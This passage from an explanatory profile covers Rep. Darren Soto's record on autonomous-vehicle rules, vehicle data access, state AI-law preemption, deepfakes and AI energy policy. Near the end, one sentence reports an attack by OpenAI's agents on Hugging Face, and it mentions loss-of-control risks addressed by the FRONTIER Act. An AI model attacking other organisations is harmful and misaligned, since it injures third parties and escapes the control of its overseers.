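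Soto's main complaint about driverless cars was the lack of federal rules. Many vehicle safety standards assume a human driver with a steering wheel and pedals, so a company with a different design may need a waiver from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Soto had worked with Beep on two waivers and called the system "kind of gray". He contrasted it with the rules for electric air taxis, which had allowed Orlando's airport to start planning a site for them.

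Soto criticized both the Biden and Trump administrations. The Biden administration had proposed a voluntary review and reporting program, and the Trump administration had followed with a framework that added innovation and commercial deployment. Soto called the result "still a little light". He also said that cuts by the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit, had eliminated half of NHTSA's autonomous vehicle staff.

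He pressed Jeff Farrah, head of the driverless-car industry's trade association, on whether the agency was slow and whether it could write rules without a new law. Farrah conceded that it had "a tremendous amount of latitude" and had historically been slow to use it. His answer weakens the case for blaming Congress alone, though a law could set deadlines the agency has never set for itself.

Soto did not propose any specific safety conditions at the hearing, but Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, wanted standardized reporting to show whether the cars were safer than human drivers. Mullin listed cases in and around his district in which driverless cars had blocked fire trucks or driven into construction zones.

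On February 10, 2026, the subcommittee voted on a national framework for autonomous vehicles, the SELF DRIVE Act (H.R. 7390), sponsored by Republican Bob Latta. The bill would set safety standards, override state laws on autonomous vehicles and allow cars without steering wheels, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). It advanced 12 to 11, with all 11 Democrats opposed, according to Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills* (2026). Soto was one of the subcommittee's Democrats, so he almost certainly voted no.

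No statement from Soto explaining that vote has surfaced. Other members objected to overriding state law and to data requirements they considered weak, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026). Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, withdrew her sponsorship and voted no, but predicted that both parties would eventually agree on a law. Soto's earlier remarks fit that position, since he had asked for federal rules without endorsing a particular version.

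As of June 2026, the Energy and Commerce Committee had not agreed on a broad driverless-car bill. In May, the Transportation and Infrastructure Committee approved the first federal framework for autonomous commercial vehicles as part of a larger transportation bill, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Soto does not sit on that committee. There is no known driverless-car bill or amendment of his own from 2025 or 2026.

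### Vehicle data

Modern cars record how they are driven, where they go and which parts are wearing out. Manufacturers control much of that information, and independent repair shops increasingly need it to fix cars.

In February 2023, Soto joined Earl "Buddy" Carter, a Georgia Republican, in restarting the Vehicle Data Access Caucus, which Carter had established in September 2022, according to Vehicle Service Pros' *House Vehicle Data Access Caucus will be essential in addressing critical concerns* (2023). The caucus was set up to discuss who should have access to vehicle data and whether it needs federal protection, according to Ratchet+Wrench's *Vehicle Data Access Caucus Addresses Data Security* (2023). A conference biography, FAV Summit's *Congressman Darren Soto*, mistakenly credits Soto with founding the caucus with Carter in 2023.

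The main bill on the subject is the REPAIR Act, led by Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, and Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, a Washington Democrat. According to Sidley's *Congress Considers Right to Repair Bill for Vehicle Owners*, it would give owners and the repair shops they choose access to a car's diagnostic and repair data. In the version Sidley describes, owners could also have their data deleted, and companies could not sell it without consent. The bill would not cover certain data from automated driving systems. At the June 2025 hearing, Dunn thanked three subcommittee colleagues for cosponsoring the bill, and Soto was not one of them.

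In May 2026 the Energy and Commerce Committee added the bill's vehicle-data provisions to the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, H.R. 7389, and approved the amended act. Only one member voted against it, amid a dispute over whether the bill would undermine Massachusetts's right-to-repair law, according to Legis1, so Soto probably voted for it if he was present. TechNet, a technology industry group, asked for further talks on the data provisions' effect on driverless cars before a floor vote.

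## Where does he stand on AI rules, state laws and deepfakes?

Soto wants Congress to write national rules for AI, and he wants states to be free to enforce their own until it does. He took that position at a hearing in May 2025, and that November he signed a letter defending state laws. He has called for disclosure rules and for limits on what AI products may do, but has given little detail on either. At two AI hearings in spring 2025 he talked about children, jobs, tariffs and energy, and did not mention severe risks such as people losing control of advanced AI.

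### What he asked for in May 2025

The Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Subcommittee held a hearing on AI regulation on May 21, 2025. A week earlier, Republicans on the full Energy and Commerce Committee had approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, and members spent much of the hearing arguing about the ban. Soto asked his only question to Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies.

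He began by praising AI, which he said makes workers and businesses more productive when they use it correctly. As his main example, he credited a federal supercomputer with coming up with the antiviral drug remdesivir during the pandemic, but the drug company Gilead had developed it years earlier.

Laws on privacy, social media, driverless cars and AI were "taking forever in Congress to pass", Soto said, "which is why the States play a key role in the meantime", according to the official transcript, *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, 2026). He accepted that his committee's job was to write "a law that suits the whole Nation". But Republican leaders had blocked a privacy bill the year before, and other bills had run into trouble in the Senate. He said a moratorium on state laws was "untenable" under those conditions.

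Soto also raised the death of Sewell Setzer III, a ninth-grader from Central Florida who killed himself after becoming deeply involved with an AI chatbot. A lawsuit blamed the chatbot's maker. Soto asked Kak what Congress should do to protect children while keeping "the right balance" on AI.

Kak answered that some harms cannot be put right afterwards, so the law has to prevent them. She wanted firm bans on the most dangerous designs, and rules requiring chatbots to tell people, and periodically remind them, that they are talking to a machine. She also wanted limits on the personal data companies collect. She thought the underlying problem was a business model that makes money by keeping users engaged and emotionally dependent.

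Soto summed up Kak's answer as "disclosure, certain rules of the road of what you can and can't do", and said the committee needed to get it done. His summary left out the data limits and the business model, the parts that would cost companies most. He may well support data limits, since he had just complained about the failed privacy bill. Disclosure alone would be a weak response to the case he raised, because a teenager can know that a chatbot is a machine and still become attached to it.

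He did not expect Congress to get the rules right the first time, and thought AI law might need "constantly reforming". He pointed to Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields websites from most liability for what their users post. He said it made sense when the internet was new, but that Congress had failed to keep up since.

Gus Bilirakis, the Florida Republican who chairs the subcommittee, disputed Soto's account of who was to blame. He reminded Soto that when Democrats ran the House, their leaders had blocked a privacy bill the committee had passed. Speaker Nancy Pelosi did hold back that bill in 2022, objecting that its protections were weaker than those in California's privacy law.

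### What the moratorium would have blocked

The ban was part of H.R. 1, the Republican tax and spending bill. For ten years, it would have stopped states, cities and counties from enforcing any law that specifically targeted AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to the R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*. R Street, a free-market think tank, supported the ban.

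The moratorium would have left general laws in force. Jay Obernolte, who had chaired the House AI Task Force, told the hearing that states could still enforce any law that did not single out AI. The R Street Institute's *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws* listed laws on unfair and deceptive practices, civil rights and defective products among those that would remain.

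If Florida had passed a law requiring companion chatbots to remind users every hour that they are not human, the state could not have enforced it under the moratorium. Florida could still have used its ordinary law against deceptive advertising to sue a company that falsely advertised its chatbot as safe for children. But that suit would normally come after a child had been harmed, which Kak argued is too late.

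Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, gave other examples in a statement that a colleague read at the hearing. He said the ban would block state laws that require companies to disclose their use of AI, restrict deepfakes in elections, and protect people when AI is used to deny them health care, housing or jobs, according to Hendrix (2025), in *Transcript*. It would also override rules on how states and cities buy and use AI.

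### The case for the ban, and Soto's answer

Supporters worried most about conflicting laws. Obernolte said state legislators had introduced more than a thousand AI bills in the first five months of 2025. He argued that large companies could afford lawyers to deal with them all, but "two innovators in a garage" could not. He also said state laws could interfere with the same bill's plan to spend $500 million modernizing the federal government with AI.

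Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, who had signed a broad state AI law in 2024, later also supported a federal moratorium. Obernolte said nobody wanted the moratorium to last ten years. He hoped Congress would replace it within months, and said the ten-year term was meant to get everyone to negotiate.

Soto and Lori Trahan, his ally on the product safety bill, objected that the moratorium would remove state protections without putting federal ones in their place. Neither defended 50 different sets of rules as a good permanent system, and Trahan told the hearing that a patchwork was bad for both businesses and consumers.

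The two sides disagreed mainly about what would get Congress to act. Trahan argued that the ban would give Congress another reason to delay. Obernolte thought state laws were the obstacle, because states with their own rules fight any federal law that would replace them. He cited privacy as an example, and the fate of the 2022 bill supports his view.

But that history doesn't justify the 2025 proposal. Companies that had already won ten years without state AI rules would have had little reason to accept federal ones, and Congress had no replacement ready. Pallone pointed out that the House AI Task Force's report had recommended studying preemption and defining it precisely. Soto had the better argument on this proposal, but he and his colleagues have yet to explain how they would pass a national law over the opposition of states that prefer their own.

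### How the moratorium ended

The House passed H.R. 1 on May 22, 2025, by 215 votes to 214, with Soto and every other Democrat voting no. The vote is weak evidence of his views on AI, because the bill also cut taxes and Medicaid and he could have opposed it for many other reasons. His remarks at the hearing the day before are better evidence.

Senate Republicans tied the ban to federal broadband money, so states that enforced their own AI laws would risk losing funds. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank that opposed the ban, argued that the wording probably put the whole $42.5 billion broadband program at risk, not just the $500 million the bill added.

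Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, then cosponsored a compromise that would have shortened the ban to five years. She soon turned against it, warning that technology companies could use the ban to "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

### The November 2025 letter

Within months, Republicans were again discussing a moratorium, this time as part of the annual defense bill, and news outlets reported that President Trump was preparing an executive order against state AI laws. Soto was one of about 80 House Democrats who signed a November 26 letter to the leaders of both chambers opposing both plans (Office of Rep. Doris Matsui, 2025, p. 7). Doris Matsui of California was the first to sign.

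The signers mainly objected that the reported order would create a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and would threaten to withhold broadband and other federal funds from states that kept laws the administration considered "onerous". They called this an "unprecedented, sweeping effort" to stop states from protecting their residents. They also objected to using a must-pass defense bill to revive a policy that the Senate had just rejected.

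They named two state laws they approved of. Utah's law requires some businesses to disclose their use of generative AI, and the state added rules for mental health chatbots in 2025. California's SB 53 sets transparency and safety requirements for the largest AI companies. The signers called the California law "a common-sense framework" and noted that Anthropic had endorsed it.

At the hearing, Soto defended the states' role in general terms. By later signing the letter, he also endorsed a specific law that regulates the companies building the most powerful AI systems, which none of his own bills would do. Still, he was one of dozens of signers and didn't write the text, so the letter is weaker evidence of his views than a bill or speech of his own.

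Congress left the moratorium out of the defense bill. Trump signed his executive order on December 11, 2025, setting up the litigation task force and directing the Commerce Department to deny some broadband money to states with AI laws it judged onerous. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration has to persuade a court to strike the law down or the state to give it up.

### The 2026 proposals

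In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan offered a different proposal, a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which would combine new federal rules with a shorter and narrower limit on the states. It would override state laws on AI development for three years, Mollenkamp reported for CQ Roll Call. The sponsors argued that people's protection should not depend on where they live, because the most advanced systems are built in one state and used in all 50, according to DLA Piper.

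A state law on how a company must test a model before release would regulate development. A law on how an employer may use that model to screen job applicants would regulate use, and states could generally keep it because the preemption is limited to development. The 2025 moratorium would have blocked both laws.

On June 16, a group of 203 state legislators from 42 states urged Congress to reject the provision, according to the Office of State Sen. Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026). Moore, a Massachusetts Democrat, helped lead the effort.

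Soto was not among the four members who joined Obernolte and Trahan in releasing the draft. His signature on the November letter doesn't settle how he would vote on the draft, because Trahan signed the same letter and released the draft with Obernolte just over six months later. In May 2025, Soto objected to blocking state laws while Congress did nothing, and a bill with federal rules would at least partly meet that objection. He would still have to decide whether those rules were strong enough to justify overriding laws like California's.

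The sponsors narrowed their plan further on July 23, when they introduced the FRONTIER Act with the same four colleagues, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill would require the largest developers to publish safety plans, submit to independent audits and report dangerous incidents. For catastrophic risks, states could not add their own requirements for developers on those three subjects, according to the bill-tracking site PRIA's *FRONTIER Act* page.

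Under the FRONTIER Act, states could still regulate how people and businesses use AI and pass laws to protect minors. Florida's hypothetical chatbot law would therefore be much more likely to survive under the act than under the 2025 moratorium. That should make the bill easier for Soto to support, given his concern about the Setzer case. He was not among the cosponsors that PRIA listed in late August.

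### Deepfakes

The main federal law on deepfakes is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed two days before the May 2025 hearing. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It covers real photographs as well as AI-made images, so it is only partly an AI law.

Energy and Commerce approved the bill on April 8, 2025, and the House passed it on April 28 by 409 votes to 2. Both opponents were Republicans, so Soto either voted for it or missed the vote. At the May hearing he cited it as proof that Congress can "get some bipartisan bills done" on technology. Debbie Dingell of Michigan, another Democrat on the committee, had a larger role than Soto, helping to lead the bill.

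The TAKE IT DOWN Act would not apply to a fake video of a candidate conceding an election unless the video was also sexual. Some states have laws against election deepfakes, and Pallone said the moratorium would block these laws, among others. Soto's opposition to the moratorium therefore helped protect them, although he did not mention election deepfakes at the hearing. The November letter listed deepfakes and targeted scams among the harms that states were already dealing with.

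Soto has also backed the QUIET Act, a federal measure on automated calls and texts, to address impersonation fraud. Like the TAKE IT DOWN Act, it targets a narrow harm that members of both parties already consider wrong. A rule on political deepfakes would be harder to write because it would have to allow parody and ordinary political attacks.

### Tariffs, investment and power

Six weeks before the moratorium hearing, Soto had spoken about AI mainly as an industry to protect. The full Energy and Commerce Committee met on April 9, 2025, to discuss the electricity and investment that AI would need. Stock markets were falling after Trump announced broad new tariffs, and Soto used his five minutes to attack them.

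Soto suggested that tariffs threaten AI more than overregulation does, asking, "So is the biggest threat to AI overregulation, or is it the tariffs?" and answering, "Duh" (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Converting Energy into Intelligence*, 2025). He cited an estimate in *Fortune* that data centers could cost 30% more to build because of tariffs on cooling systems, transformers, cables and other equipment. David Turk, a former deputy energy secretary under President Biden, agreed that tariffs raised costs and uncertainty.

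Soto then asked whether falling share prices would leave technology companies with less to invest in AI. He said Google's shares had dropped 27% since Trump took office and those of Micron, a memory-chip maker, had dropped 41%. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, declined to speak for the company but warned that "we are toast" if entrepreneurs could no longer raise money for risky ideas. Manish Bhatia of Micron said demand for memory was still growing and the company planned for the long term, but he wanted Congress to keep a tax credit for chip factories.

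Soto's worry about capital looks overdone, since both companies' shares later recovered. His point about construction costs was stronger, because a data center needs the same transformers and cables regardless of its owner's share price.

He finished by praising the ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law meant to speed up the licensing of nuclear reactors, and asking how that would help AI. Turk said nuclear power was an important source of steady, clean electricity, but that solar, wind and batteries could reach the grid sooner.

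Soto did not mention safety rules in this exchange or say who should pay for the new power supply, but other Democrats raised both issues. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York asked whether utilities would pass the cost of serving data centers on to households, and Turk said they would. Kim Schrier of Washington asked Schmidt for written suggestions on AI guardrails. A California Democrat said Congress had to override state law on both privacy and AI, so Democrats were already divided on preemption before the moratorium.

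### Severe risks from advanced AI

At the April hearing, Schmidt testified that nobody in the room was prepared for what AI would bring. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, said AI would soon be able to carry out cyberattacks and suggested testing whether models could help create biological weapons. Soto did not take up any of these points in April, and in May he focused on children and chatbots.

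Two short exchanges are limited evidence, because members get five minutes each, the April hearing was about energy, and both exchanges took place before the 2026 incidents that made severe risks a higher priority in Congress. His signature on the November letter is also some evidence of concern about such risks, since California's SB 53 is largely about catastrophic risks. But the signers presented the law as a model of sensible regulation, and the dangers they described were scams, deepfakes, bias, and chatbots that had encouraged suicide or fed delusions.

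By September 2026 some of his colleagues had gone much further. Trahan and Don Beyer of Virginia led a letter from ten House members asking party leaders for an "urgent Congressional response" to recent AI incidents. They wanted Congress to act on "warning shots before true catastrophes occur". The letter followed an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and AI researchers' warnings of existential risks, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026).

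Soto did not sign the letter, but it had only ten signers, most of them members who already specialized in AI, so his absence is very weak evidence of his opinion. The FRONTIER Act would be a better test, because it deals directly with loss of control and with accidents or attacks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. It would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Supporting it would commit Soto to much stronger federal power over AI companies than he has proposed himself.
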